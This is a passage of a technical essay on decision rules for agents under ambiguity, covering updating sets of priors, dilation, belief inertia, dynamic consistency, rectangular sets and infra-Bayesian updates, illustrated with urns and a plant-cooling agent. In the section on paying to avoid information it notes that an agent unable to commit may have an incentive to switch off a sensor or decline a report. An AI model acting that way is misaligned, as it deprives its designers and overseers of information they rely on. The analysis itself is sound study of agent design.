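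Some newer rules lie between these methods. *Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill 2019) has the agent keep the conditional beliefs in which it is most confident. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* has the agent revise a benchmark prior within a set of plausible priors. The designer has to supply the confidence levels for the first rule and the benchmark for the second.

### Dempster's rule and sure loss

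*Dempster's rule*, which the statistician Arthur Dempster proposed in the 1960s, works with the highest probabilities in the set. The new upper limit for an event A after evidence B is

[highest probability of A and B together] / [highest probability of B].

The new lower limit for A is 1 minus the new upper limit for "not A". Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that this rule agrees with maximum-likelihood updating where both apply. The *geometric rule* instead sets the new lower limit to the lowest probability of A and B together, divided by the lowest probability of B.

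Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, compare the rules on an old puzzle. Three prisoners, A, B and C, face execution, but one of them, chosen at random, will receive parole. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard, who cannot lie, names B. If C is the one to be paroled, the guard had to name B. If A is, he could have named either, and nobody knows the probability d that he would have picked B. So A's chance of survival is now

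(d/3) / (d/3 + 1/3) = d / (1 + d).

With prior-by-prior updating, A's chance can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, because it uses the value of d that makes the guard most likely to name B, which is 1. If he had named C, the rule would have used d = 0 and also given 1/2. A's chance therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever prisoner the guard names.

An agent that reasons this way will lose money. Before the guard speaks, it will pay 6 for a bet that pays 10 if A dies, which it values at 6.67. Afterwards, it will pay 4.50 for a bet that pays 10 if A lives, which it values at 5. It has spent 10.50 and will collect 10 whether A lives or dies. Statisticians call this a *sure loss*. A sure loss can arise when every possible result moves an event's probability above its whole previous range, or when every result moves it below. The geometric rule errs in the other direction,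 giving A no chance of survival whichever prisoner the guard names.

Prior-by-prior updating cannot do this. Before the guard speaks, one distribution in the set gives A's survival the lowest probability. That probability is a weighted average of the probabilities the same distribution gives after each possible answer, so at least one of these is no higher than the original. The lower limit therefore cannot rise after every answer, and by the same reasoning the upper limit cannot fall after every answer. This protects an agent that judges each bet separately. A maxmin agent that compares its whole holdings before and after each trade can still lose, as the one trading on Ellsberg's urn did.

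Gong and Meng also describe an invented election poll with two candidates and two parties. In the poll, 40 per cent of people state both their candidate and their party, 20 per cent state only their candidate, 20 per cent state only their party, and 20 per cent state neither. The figures treat both candidates and both parties alike. The table shows how each rule changes a candidate's possible share of the vote after the agent learns a voter's party.

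| Rule | Prisoner A survives, after either name | Voter supports the candidate, after either party |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 1/3 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 1/2 | 0.17 to 0.83 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

Dempster's rule widens the range for the vote, while the geometric rule narrows it. Gong and Meng prove that when the evidence has two possible results and either rule widens a range whatever the result, the other narrows it. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), a study of when ranges narrow, reports the same conflict. A range that is certain to narrow is suspicious too, because the agent could have narrowed it without looking at the evidence.

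Dempster's rule suits some kinds of evidence. In another of Gong and Meng's examples, a boxer fights a wrestler, nobody has any idea who will win, and someone tosses a fair coin. A witness then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a chance of exactly 1/2. This is right if the witness means that the coin decided the fight, but not if he just happened to see both results. A designer therefore has to specify what messages the agent could have received and why it received this one.

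In *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities*, Wheeler replies that a theory built around avoiding sure loss has only one of the problems Gong and Meng describe, *dilation*.

### Dilation

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated event X has an unknown probability p between 0 and 1. The agent does not see the coin and learns only whether "heads" and "X" agree, meaning that both are true or both are false. Under any given p, they agree with probability ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½. The coin lands heads and X occurs with probability ½ × p, and it lands heads and X does not occur with probability ½ × (1 − p). Dividing each by ½ gives

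P(heads | agree) = p and P(heads | disagree) = 1 − p.

Since p could be anything between 0 and 1, either message moves the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. This is dilation, in which every possible result of an observation widens the agent's range of probabilities for an event. Likelihood thresholds do not prevent it, because every prior gave each message the same probability, so the agent keeps them all.

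Before the message, a bet that costs 4 and pays 10 on heads has an expected profit of 1 under every prior, so a maxmin agent accepts it. After either message, the worst case is a loss of 4, so the agent refuses. A Bayesian who thinks X has a probability of 0.7 would accept after "agree", with an expected profit of 3, and refuse after "disagree". The two messages are equally likely, so hearing one raises this Bayesian's expected profit from 1 to 1.5. The maxmin agent would rather not hear the message, which complicates planning.

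Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. One of their results, as Pedersen and Wheeler explain in *Demystifying Dilation*, is that an event can dilate only if the agent's priors disagree about how it relates to the evidence, with at least one prior making the event more likely after a given message and at least one making it less likely. In the example, the coin is independent of X, but it is independent of the message only when p is exactly 1/2.

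An engineer can meet the same problem with an untested sensor. Suppose half of all pumps of some type are faulty, and a sensor reads correctly with unknown probability p, whether or not the pump is faulty. If p can be anything from 0 to 1, either reading widens the probability of a fault from 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. If the engineer knows that the sensor is right at least half the time, a "faulty" reading gives a range of 0.5 to 1 and a "sound" reading gives 0 to 0.5, so the agent can act on the readings.

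### Whether dilation refutes sets of priors

The philosopher Roger White regards dilation as a decisive objection to imprecise belief. The agent knows the coin is fair, and it seems to learn nothing about the toss when told that the result matches an event it knows nothing about. Topey's *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* develops this into a charge of inconsistency. Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, roughly, someone who knows what they will rationally believe later should believe it now. The agent knows that its range for heads will soon be 0 to 1, so it should adopt that range now, but it also knows that the probability is now 1/2.

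James Joyce replies that the message is highly relevant to the coin even though the agent is ignorant about X. If the agent hears "agree" and later learns that X had a probability of 0.95, it should give heads a probability of 0.95 too. An agent that had discarded the message could not do this. Joyce argues that White mistakes not knowing how two things interact for knowing that they are independent.

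A clinical trial makes the defence more intuitive. In an example from Gong and Meng, two patients, Oreta and Tang, are randomly assigned different treatments. Before the assignment, each has an even chance of improving more than the other. Once we learn that Tang has received the first treatment, we may have no idea who will do better. The probability of 1/2 was based on the random assignment, not on any knowledge of the treatments, so it makes sense to give it up once we know the assignment. Raiffa's advice to toss a coin before betting on an unknown urn is similar, since the gambler's chance of winning is 1/2 only until he sees how the coin landed.

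Topey's objection also has a partial answer. Each prior obeys Reflection by itself, because p and 1 − p average 1/2. The problem comes from looking only at the ranges. Heads has a probability of 0 after "agree" only if p is 0, and after "disagree" only if p is 1, so no single prior gives heads a probability of 0 after both messages. An agent that keeps track of each prior can calculate that a plan to accept the bet whichever message arrives has an expected profit of ½(10p − 4) + ½(10(1 − p) − 4) = 1, whatever p is. The agent still has to stick to this plan after hearing the message, and it won't if it applies maxmin afresh.

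Pedersen and Wheeler think that White and Joyce are each half right. With a single prior, a message leaves the estimate of an event unchanged exactly when the two are independent. With a set of priors, the range for the event can stay the same even if the event and the message are dependent under some of the priors. A designer who knows that a message is irrelevant to the estimate can therefore build this into the set. Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation "improper" if it arises only because the set leaves out something the agent knows. They do not insist that their own model of the coin is correct. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, later showed that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's general theorems were false, though this does not affect the calculation for the coin.

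Another possible solution is to change the updating rule. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always used the most precise estimate available, which would leave the coin's probability at 1/2, but this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have also considered whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on the permitted sets, would solve the problem.

White's argument works better against acting on the agent's worst belief than against the beliefs themselves. The wider range correctly reflects that the coin's result now depends on something unknown. But a maxmin agent that makes a new choice after the message gives up an expected profit of 1 without any evidence that the coin is biased. Someone who wanted to stop it from acting could keep sending it readings from instruments of unknown reliability. Gong and Meng are less worried about this, because an agent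 that turns down a bet does not lose money. That is reasonable for a gambler who can walk away, but an agent running a cooling system has to choose some setting, and refusing to act may do harm.

### Belief inertia

A set can also fail to learn because its range never narrows. Suppose the agent wants to predict the next flip of a coin of unknown bias. Its priors over the bias are *Beta distributions*, a standard family that two numbers can describe: the expected share of heads t, which is between 0 and 1, and the strength s, which is above 0 and works like a number of imaginary earlier flips. After h heads in n real flips, such a prior gives heads a probability of

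(s × t + h) / (s + n).

If the set contains every Beta prior, the prediction ranges from 0 to 1 however many flips the agent sees, even though the agent updates each prior on the data. This is called *belief inertia*. It happens because, for any number of flips, some priors have such a large s that the data barely move their predictions from t, and t can be as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

Fixing the strength at 2 solves the problem. After eight heads in ten flips, the prediction is (2t + 8)/12, which lies between 0.67 and 0.83. With strength s and n flips, the width of the range is s/(s + n), so a strength of 2 takes 198 flips to narrow the range to 0.01. With a strength of 10, the same ten flips would leave a range of 0.40 to 0.90. The designer has to justify the choice of s, which determines how quickly the agent learns.

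Maximum-likelihood updating also avoids inertia, but it makes the agent overreact to evidence. If the set contains every Beta prior, the priors that best predict the data are those concentrated most tightly around the observed share of heads. The agent would therefore predict heads with probability 0.8 after eight heads in ten flips, and would be almost certain of another head after a single flip that landed heads.

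Gong and Meng prove that inertia occurs beyond coin examples. Under complete ignorance, when an event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, neither prior-by-prior updating nor the geometric rule can narrow that range using evidence whose lowest probability is above 0. Dempster's rule can narrow it, but risks a sure loss.

A maxmin agent that uses a bare list of models has the same problem. The cooling agent that applies maxmin to M1, M2 and M3 acts as if its set included a prior that is certain of M3, and Bayes' rule cannot change a weight of 1. It would keep the old setting even after a million successful trials, because every success is possible under M3. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this by choosing its set afresh from a posterior, so unlikely models can drop out. Knox (2003), in *Foundations for Learning How to Invest when Returns are Uncertain*, repeats a similar complaint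 that explanations of stock returns based on aversion to uncertainty often rely on investors who ignore data and always expect the worst.

Heyen recommends leaving out priors that assign certainty to anything. For the cooling agent, this works if the designer also sets a specific upper limit, below 1, on M3's weight. With a limit of 0.99, eleven passes in a row bring the highest weight below 0.20, and the agent switches to New. With a limit of 0.999999, the switch takes 26 passes. If the designer requires only that the weight be below 1, then after any number of passes, some prior will still give M3 enough weight to prevent the switch.

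With a short list of models, a designer can be very cautious at the start, because each pass divides the odds on M3 by 1.8. Caution takes more evidence to overcome with the Beta priors, where doubling the strength doubles the number of flips needed to reach a given width. In both cases, the designer has to limit how much evidence it takes to shift any prior in the set.

Such a limit does not rule out dilation, and *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in certain robust Bayesian models dilation can persist as data accumulate. Before deployment, a designer can simulate data from each model and count how many observations the agent needs before it changes its choice. The designer can also use these simulations to find any sensor for which every possible reading widens the range of probabilities for something the agent acts on, then calibrate that sensor or set limits on its error rate.

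## Planning over several steps without reversing the plan

A maxmin agent can update every prior correctly and still abandon the plan it judged best at the start. Adding one step to Ellsberg's urn example shows this. The urn again holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion, and someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 10 whatever it does. If it is not, the agent is told so and then bets on black or red, winning 10 if correct.

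At the start, the plan "red" amounts to a bet on red or yellow, worth 6.67, and the plan "black" amounts to a bet on black or yellow, worth 3.33 in the worst case. The agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Now suppose the agent hears "not yellow". A bet on black is now worth 3.33 in the worst case and a bet on red is worth 0, as in the money pump on this urn, so the agent bets on black. It has reversed its plan, even though it knew from the start that it might hear this message.

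A bet on yellow hedges a bet on red only until the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. The agent then reverses its plan, which economists call *dynamic inconsistency*. At each later step, a dynamically consistent agent still wants to carry out the plan it judged best at the start.

### Paying to avoid information

An agent has a reason to avoid information that it foresees will change its mind. Suppose it can bet either before or after hearing whether the ball is yellow. If it bets early, it can choose red and secure 6.67. If it waits, it will choose black, which makes waiting worth only 3.33, so it would pay up to 3.33 to bet early. A Bayesian would never pay for this, because hearing "not yellow" doesn't change which color it prefers. It prefers red both before and after if it gives red a probability above one third, and black both times if the probability is lower.

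Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who chose not to look at the data should be embarrassed. They find the result especially odd because economists usually use ambiguity to describe people who lack reliable information, and such people should value information more, not less.

Siniscalchi replies that the agent is buying commitment. An agent that bets early knows less than one that waits, but it also fixes its bet. The message has no value of its own in this example, because the bet matters only if the ball is not yellow, so the agent can choose as if it already knew that.

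He then changes the example to make the message useful. The agent must now bet either on "black or yellow" or on "red", and yellow no longer pays automatically. Without the message, these bets are worth 3.33 and 0 respectively. If the agent will hear the message and can commit to a response, it can bet on "red" after "not yellow" and on "black or yellow" after "yellow". This plan wins on red or yellow and is worth 6.67, so the message adds 3.33. If the agent cannot commit, it will bet on "black or yellow" after either message, and the message adds nothing.

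An agent that can commit to a response to every message never loses by receiving one, because it can commit to ignoring it. This holds for any agent with complete and transitive preferences.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people sometimes have good reasons to commit themselves, for example to influence an opponent or to resist cigarettes. But an agent constructs its own model of its uncertainty, so they think it should revise that model instead of working around it. Siniscalchi sees no useful distinction between a craving and a preference that the agent has examined and kept. Whichever side is right about rationality, a designer has a practical reason to care whether an agent can commit, because one that cannot may have an incentive to switch off a sensor or decline a report.

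### Sunk costs

A designer could make the agent keep to its original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that the agent will then respond to sunk costs. In their example, a yellow ball initially pays nothing, but the agent can pay a fee S in advance to raise that payoff to 10. If it then learns that the ball is not yellow, it bets on black or red, whether or not it paid the fee.

If the agent declines to pay the fee S, the plan "black" is worth 3.33 and the plan "red" is worth 0. If it pays, "red" is worth 6.67 − S and "black" is worth 3.33 − S, so it pays whenever S is below 3.33. With a fee of 3 it pays and later bets on red, while with a fee of 3.50 it declines and later bets on black. The bets differ even though, in both cases, the agent knows when it bets that the ball is not yellow, a correct bet adds 10, and any fee it paid can't be recovered.

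The agent bets on red because of the payoff it would have received on yellow, and it would do the same if it had got that payoff for free. The fee doesn't affect the choice, because subtracting 3 from every outcome lowers the value of both plans by 3. This makes the behaviour less like the familiar mistake of continuing a bad project to justify money already spent. But the agent is still basing its bet on an outcome that can no longer happen.

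### Two out of three

In decision theory, *consequentialism* means that a choice depends only on what can still happen. A consequentialist agent that learns that the ball is not yellow must make the same bet whether yellow would have paid 0 or 10. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to make the bet it planned. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences cannot satisfy both conditions, because it plans to bet on black if yellow pays 0 and on red if yellow pays 10.

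Siniscalchi describes this as a choice of two from three: full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. An agent that satisfied both consequentialism and dynamic consistency for every possible piece of information would obey the sure-thing principle, so it could not make Ellsberg's choices. A designer can also keep all three in part.

An agent that uses the smooth rule instead of maxmin can still reverse its plan. Suppose it thinks the urn is equally likely to hold no red balls or 60, and uses the exponential formula with θ = 5. At the start, "red" is worth 6.67 and "black" 5.63. After the agent learns "not yellow", "red" is worth 4.02 and "black" 4.35, so its preference reverses. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, study an agent that learns which of two events has occurred.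 They find that a smooth agent can satisfy both conditions if there is no ambiguity about which event will occur, or none about what happens within each event. Otherwise it must use the exponential formula and hold beliefs under which the probability of an event does not affect how it ranks options within that event.

Many problems with several steps cause no reversal. In the trial of the cooling system's new setting, the weight on M3, the model under which the setting fails, could be anything from 0 to 0.30. Every plan for responding to the trial does worse under M3 than under the usual mixture of M1 and M2, so 0.30 is the worst weight for all of them, and the agent acts like a Bayesian who starts with that weight on M3. Its best plan, worth 71.98, is to adopt New after a pass and Ask after a failure, and it still prefers this plan when the result arrives. A reversal can occur only if different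 plans have different worst cases, as "red" and "black" do after the message, so a reviewer can check for this first.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep consequentialism and dynamic consistency and restrict the set of priors instead. They require a *rectangular set*, in which the agent can combine any allowed probability of the next message with any allowed beliefs after that message. If the agent will learn whether event E has occurred, the set must contain every distribution of the form

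α × P₁ + (1 − α) × P₂,

where α is any allowed probability of E, P₁ is any allowed distribution given E, and P₂ is any allowed distribution given that E has not occurred. With more steps, the same must hold at each one.

Their theorem concerns an agent whose preferences satisfy the maxmin axioms after every history. Given some further conditions, mainly on how it values outcomes over time, the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates prior by prior. The designer can enlarge any set of priors to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, called its *rectangular hull*.

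In the urn example, the probability of the message "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and so can the probability of black after that message. In the original set, these two probabilities are linked. They are 1/3 and 1 if there are no red balls, and 1 and 1/3 if there are 60. Their product, the probability of black before the message, is therefore always 1/3. The rectangular hull allows every pairing of the two probabilities, so the product can be anything from 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to 1 × 1 = 1.

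The plan "red" is now worth 0 at the start, because its worst case combines an urn without yellow balls at the first step with an urn without red balls at the second. No such urn exists, since 60 of the balls are red or yellow. The plan "black" is still worth 3.33, so the agent plans to bet on black and does so. It has become consistent by changing its original choice. It would also pay nothing for a simple bet on "red or yellow", even though it knows this bet wins two times in three.

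Epstein and Schneider point out this reversal themselves, using a milder version of the urn with 15 to 45 balls of each uncertain colour. In this version, the probability of black becomes a range from 0.20 to 0.56, the value of "red" falls from 6.67 to 4.44, and the value of "black" stays at 5. They conclude that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings.

Rectangular sets are more natural when the uncertainty at each step is separate. Epstein and Schneider give the example of a quantity that moves up or down by 1 in each period. The agent knows only a range for the probability of moving up. If earlier movements tell the agent nothing about the next one, every combination of probabilities in that range is possible. An agent might face this if a plant's load changes for unrelated reasons each day, or if an opponent can tamper with the odds between steps, which nobody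 can do to the urn after the draw.

They also distinguish the models an agent considers possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The decision set may be larger, with distributions the agent does not consider possible included only so that it can reason backwards from the last step. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) develops this idea with axioms under which an agent replaces the set its evidence supports with that set's rectangular hull.

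In their example, an urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. A bet on "blue or yellow" therefore wins with probability exactly one half. Before placing other bets, the agent will learn whether the ball is in the group "red or blue" or the group "yellow or pink". After either message, the bet's chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, a widening called dilation. The hull lets the share of red balls in the first group differ from the share of yellow balls in the second, so the bet's chance of winning ranges from 0 to 1 at the start as well. The agent no longer changes its mind, but it now ignores the fact that these shares are equal.

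The required set also depends on the order of the messages, as *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) stresses. If the agent in Ellsberg's urn first learns whether the ball is black, the original set is already rectangular, because "black" has a known probability and all the ambiguity lies in the next step. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not work only when information arrives in a convenient order. A designer who knows the order in which an agent's sensors report can accept this restriction, but would have to rebuild the set if that order changed.

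### The robust Bellman equation

Rectangularity also makes long planning problems much easier to compute. In a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential choice, the next state depends only on the present state s and the agent's action a. Let P(s, a) be the set of plausible distributions over the next state s′, let r be the reward and let γ be a discount factor below 1. In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published versions of the *robust Bellman equation*:

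V(s) = max over a of { min over p in P(s, a) of [ sum over s′ of p(s′) × (r(s, a, s′) + γ × V(s′)) ] }.

V(s) is the best worst-case value the agent can secure from state s. To calculate it, a planner starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats the calculation with the result. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1 per cent of its original size within 44 rounds.

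Under rectangularity, the worst transition from one state does not restrict the worst transition from another. The planner can therefore solve a small minimisation for each state and action instead of searching over whole models, which can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément presents rectangularity as the minimal assumption for this kind of dynamic programming.

The drawback is extra caution, which a small example of Grand-Clément's illustrates. From a starting state, an agent chooses between two actions. Each leads either to a good state, with a reward of 1, or to a bad state, with no reward, and the agent then returns to the start. If the first action leads to the good state with probability p, the second does so with probability 1 − p. If the agent knows that p is either 0 or 1 and never changes, it can toss a coin to choose its first action, remember where that action led, and reach the good state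 every time after that.

The equation above treats each action separately, so in the worst case both actions lead to the bad state and the agent expects no reward. Planners can instead use a weaker condition that links the actions in each state, so that one of them must work. An agent that chooses between them by coin toss on every visit then reaches the good state half the time. But if p can take a new worst-case value on each visit, remembering earlier visits doesn't help the agent. Rectangular planning is therefore a poor fit for an unknown fact that stays the same, such as whether a particular plant suits the new setting.

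Some sets lie between these extremes. Grand-Clément covers the "lightning does not strike twice" set, which limits how many states can depart from the reference model. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) mentions another, in which common factors link the transitions from different states and planning stays tractable. Such sets keep some of the links between states that a fully rectangular set would discard.

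### Consistent planning

Siniscalchi prefers to keep the original set and give up dynamic consistency. Under *consistent planning*, the agent works out what it will want to do at each later step, then chooses the best plan that it will actually carry out.

In the urn example, the agent starts with the last step and finds that it will bet on black after the message "not yellow", so waiting for the message is worth 3.33. If it can bet early, it chooses red and secures 6.67, or 5.67 after a fee of 1. If it cannot, it takes the later bet on black as given when making its earlier decisions.

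A consistent planner avoids the money pump, in which an agent pays to exchange "black or yellow" for "red or yellow" and later switches to black. The planner foresees the switch and refuses the first trade. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that taking such a loss is irrational.

The agent can use this method without enlarging its set of plausible models or remembering earlier plans, so it can keep all the links between its probabilities. But it must accurately forecast its own later choices. If a software update changes how the agent evaluates bets, a plan based on its old behaviour may be worse than no plan.

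### Letting the update depend on the plan

Another response is to give up consequentialism. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that an agent should update its priors so that they support the plan it has already chosen. Al-Najjar and Weinstein apply this method to the urn. If the plan is "red", the agent drops every prior that gave red an initial probability below one sixth (fewer than 15 red balls). After "not yellow", red and black each have a probability between one third and two thirds. Both bets are worth 3.33, so the agent has no reason to leave its plan. Dropping slightly more priors makes it strictly prefer red.

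If yellow pays nothing, the plan is "black" and the agent keeps all its priors. The same message then leaves the probability of red anywhere from 0 to two thirds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a payoff the agent can no longer receive has changed its beliefs about the ball. They also call the method circular, because the agent must know its best plan before it can update, and the update then leads it to follow that plan. Working out the whole plan can take far more computation than finding the best response to the one message that arrives.

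Siniscalchi shares some of this discomfort but finds no inconsistency in the method. An agent that gives up consequentialism is meant to take its earlier situation into account, so the fact that it does is a weak objection.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* reaches a similar result by updating only the least-favourable prior, the one under which the best available plan earns the least. In the urn example, that minimum is 6.67, and every prior that gives red a probability between one third and two thirds produces it. If the agent starts with a probability of one half for red, it raises this to 0.60 after learning "not yellow" and bets on red as planned. If yellow pays nothing, however, the least-favourable priors are those that give red at most one third, so the agent's beliefs again depend on the problem it faces.

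An advantage of updating a single prior is that a reviewer can check whether anybody who had seen the data could hold the updated prior. A probability of 0.60 for red easily passes this check. In problems of choosing treatments and combining evidence, the same check shows that minimax regret can recommend actions that are hard to defend after seeing the data.

### The infra-Bayesian update

Infra-Bayesianism, which judges each hypothesis by its worst distribution, keeps the original plan without dropping any priors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of its update. The agent stores each member of its set as a pair (m, b). The *measure* m is like a probability distribution, but its total may be less than 1. The agent adds the *offset* b, which starts at 0, to the expected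 return.

When the agent observes an event L, each pair changes as follows:

(m, b) → (m restricted to L, b + the return that m expected outside L).

The agent does not immediately divide m by the probability of L, as it would under Bayes' rule. A prior that gave L a low probability therefore has a small measure, and most of its value comes from the offset.

In the urn example, L is "not yellow" and the return outside L is 10. If q is the initial probability of red, the offset is 10 × (2/3 − q). A bet on red adds 10q, for a total of 6.67 whatever q is. A bet on black adds 3.33, bringing the total to 10 × (1 − q). The table shows the result for three possible urns.

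| Red balls | Probability of "not yellow" | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 60 | 1 | 0 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

The worst case is 6.67 for red and 3.33 for black, as it was before the message, so the agent bets on red. Without the offsets, red would be worth 0 in the urn with no red balls, and the agent would switch to black. The offset accounts for the fact that this urn had many yellow balls and would probably have paid out already.

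The full update also rescales the set so that a sure return of 0 has value 0 and a sure return of 1 has value 1. If we measure the urn's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, both conditions already hold, so rescaling changes nothing. In other problems, the agent subtracts the same amount from every offset and multiplies everything by the same factor, which doesn't change how it ranks its options. With a single prior, the full update reduces to Bayes' rule.

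The infra-Bayesian agent gives up consequentialism, like Hanany and Klibanoff's. If yellow pays nothing, every offset is 0 and the agent bets on black, so it would make the same choices in the sunk-cost example. It also has to know what it would have gained on the branches it did not reach. This is easy in the urn example, because a yellow ball pays 10 whatever the agent does. If the agent had faced further choices after "yellow", the offset would depend on its policy for those choices.

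The evidence from working agents is limited so far. Aryal and colleagues implemented the update for repeated choices in which the state does not change, and left planning over several steps to later work. In one experiment, an agent chose between two arms that paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was safe or risky as ambiguous. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as that of a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that thought only 1 per cent were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. These results bear on the value of worst-case choice when the prior is badly wrong,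 but they do not test whether the agent keeps to a plan.

### Hill's reappraisal

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that the conflict depends on a hidden assumption about what the agent expects to hear. Dynamic consistency requires a plan to match the agent's later preferences in the situations the agent planned for. The standard argument assumes the agent expects to hear either "yellow" or "not yellow". But the agent may also think it could hear nothing, or the exact colour.

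Suppose the agent thinks it may hear nothing. After "not yellow" it will prefer to bet on black, but after silence it will still prefer the plan "red". Its later preferences favor different plans, so an initial preference for "red" need not conflict with them. In Hill's numerical example, silence has a probability of two thirds and "yellow" has a probability between 1/12 and 1/6. Applied to the urn, these probabilities make "red" worth 5.28 at the start and "black" 3.89. If yellow pays nothing, black is worth 2.78 and red 0. The agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices and is dynamically consistent in Hill's sense, without giving up consequentialism.

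Hill proves that dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set if the agent is certain that it will hear "yellow" or "not yellow" and nothing else. An agent with such a set does not make Ellsberg's choices. Hill takes this as a new defence of rectangular sets for agents that know exactly which messages they could receive. An analyst who finds that an agent's set is not rectangular should check whether the agent and the analyst are assuming the same sequence of messages.

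Hill applies the same reasoning to information. What an agent expects to learn depends on whether it accepts a report, so it should judge each option by the beliefs it would have after choosing it. He proves that a consistent agent never has a reason to refuse information if the set of priors it would have after accepting lies inside the set it would have after declining. On this account, agents refuse information only when accepting it means losing other information. For example, suppose an agent expects to learn whether the ball is black, and someone offers to tell it whether the ball is yellow. It accepts if it will receive both reports, but may refuse if the report on yellow replaces the one on black. With Hill's numbers, a choice between betting on black and betting on red is worth 3.33 if the agent bets at once, but only 1.33 if it waits for the report on yellow.

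This correction helps when an agent does not know what it will observe next, which is common outside the laboratory. It is less convincing for the original urn, because an agent that agrees to hear about yellow would have to stop treating the probability of black as exactly one third, even though agreeing does not change the number of black balls. Hill can reply that the set reflects more than the agent's beliefs about the urn, but then the agent is again acting on probabilities it knows to be wrong.

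### Choosing a repair when the agent can commit

An agent that can commit to a policy in advance should compare whole policies under the original set of models, choose the one with the best worst case, and carry it out. In the urn example, this policy has a worst-case expected payoff of 6.67. The infra-Bayesian update suits such an agent best because it lets the agent process observations one at a time without changing that choice. The table compares the repairs by their worst-case expected payoff over urns that could exist.

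| Approach | Bet after "not yellow" | Worst-case expected payoff | What the designer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | Black | 3.33 | The agent reverses its plan |
| Rectangular hull | Black | 3.33 | The agent ignores the known probability of black |
| Consistent planning | Black, unless it can bet early | 3.33, or 6.67 minus any fee for betting early | The agent may pay to avoid information |
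| Priors chosen to fit the plan | Red | 6.67 | The bet depends on what yellow would have paid |
| Infra-Bayesian update | Red | 6.67 | The bet depends on what yellow would have paid |

The objection about sunk costs has less force for this agent. It bets on red because the whole policy guarantees more, just as someone with insurance pays the premium even in a year without a fire. The designer judges the policy before the draw, when a yellow ball is still possible.

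Many systems cannot commit to a plan, because they compute a new one from their current state each time they act and keep no record of the branches they have left behind. Consistent planning is safer for them because it does not assume they will follow an earlier plan. In a problem with thousands of states, comparing whole policies may take too much computation, and a rectangular set may be the only practical choice. A rectangular set is also the right choice if an opponent can change the odds between steps.

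A commitment is also only as good as the models behind it. If the cooling agent discovers a coolant leak that none of its models allowed for, having looked best at the start is a poor reason to continue with a policy. The designer should therefore prevent the agent from changing its mind in ways the original models predicted, but let people replace the policy when something happens that those models did not cover.

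## Keeping a cautious agent from doing nothing

Suppose the designer of the cooling agent anticipates the coolant leak and adds a fourth model, M4, in which a leak ruins the plant whatever the agent does.

| Action | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | 60 | 55 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 90 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Maxmin can no longer rank the three actions, even if M4 has a weight of one in a billion. Expected utility ranks them as before, because M4 lowers every action's average by the same proportion. M4 doesn't change the minimax regret ranking either, just as the earthquake didn't.

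The designer could delete M4, which gives no reason to prefer one action to another. A rich class of models is harder to fix, because for each action it contains a model in which that action leads to disaster. One model agrees with M1 until the agent switches to the new setting, then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Another predicts the same disaster if the agent keeps the old setting for one more day. Past evidence cannot count against either model, because both have made the same predictions as M1 so far. If the agent's set includes one such model for every action, every worst case is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose any action over another, a problem called *paralysis*. The designer cannot delete all these models, because some of them may be right. For example, running a plant above its rated pressure for the first time may destroy it.

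### Why inaction is no way out

Doing nothing can be dangerous, even for an agent that cannot choose what to do, because a plant without cooling overheats. For any system already in charge of something, leaving the controls alone is also an action, and a rich class of models includes some in which that action ends badly.

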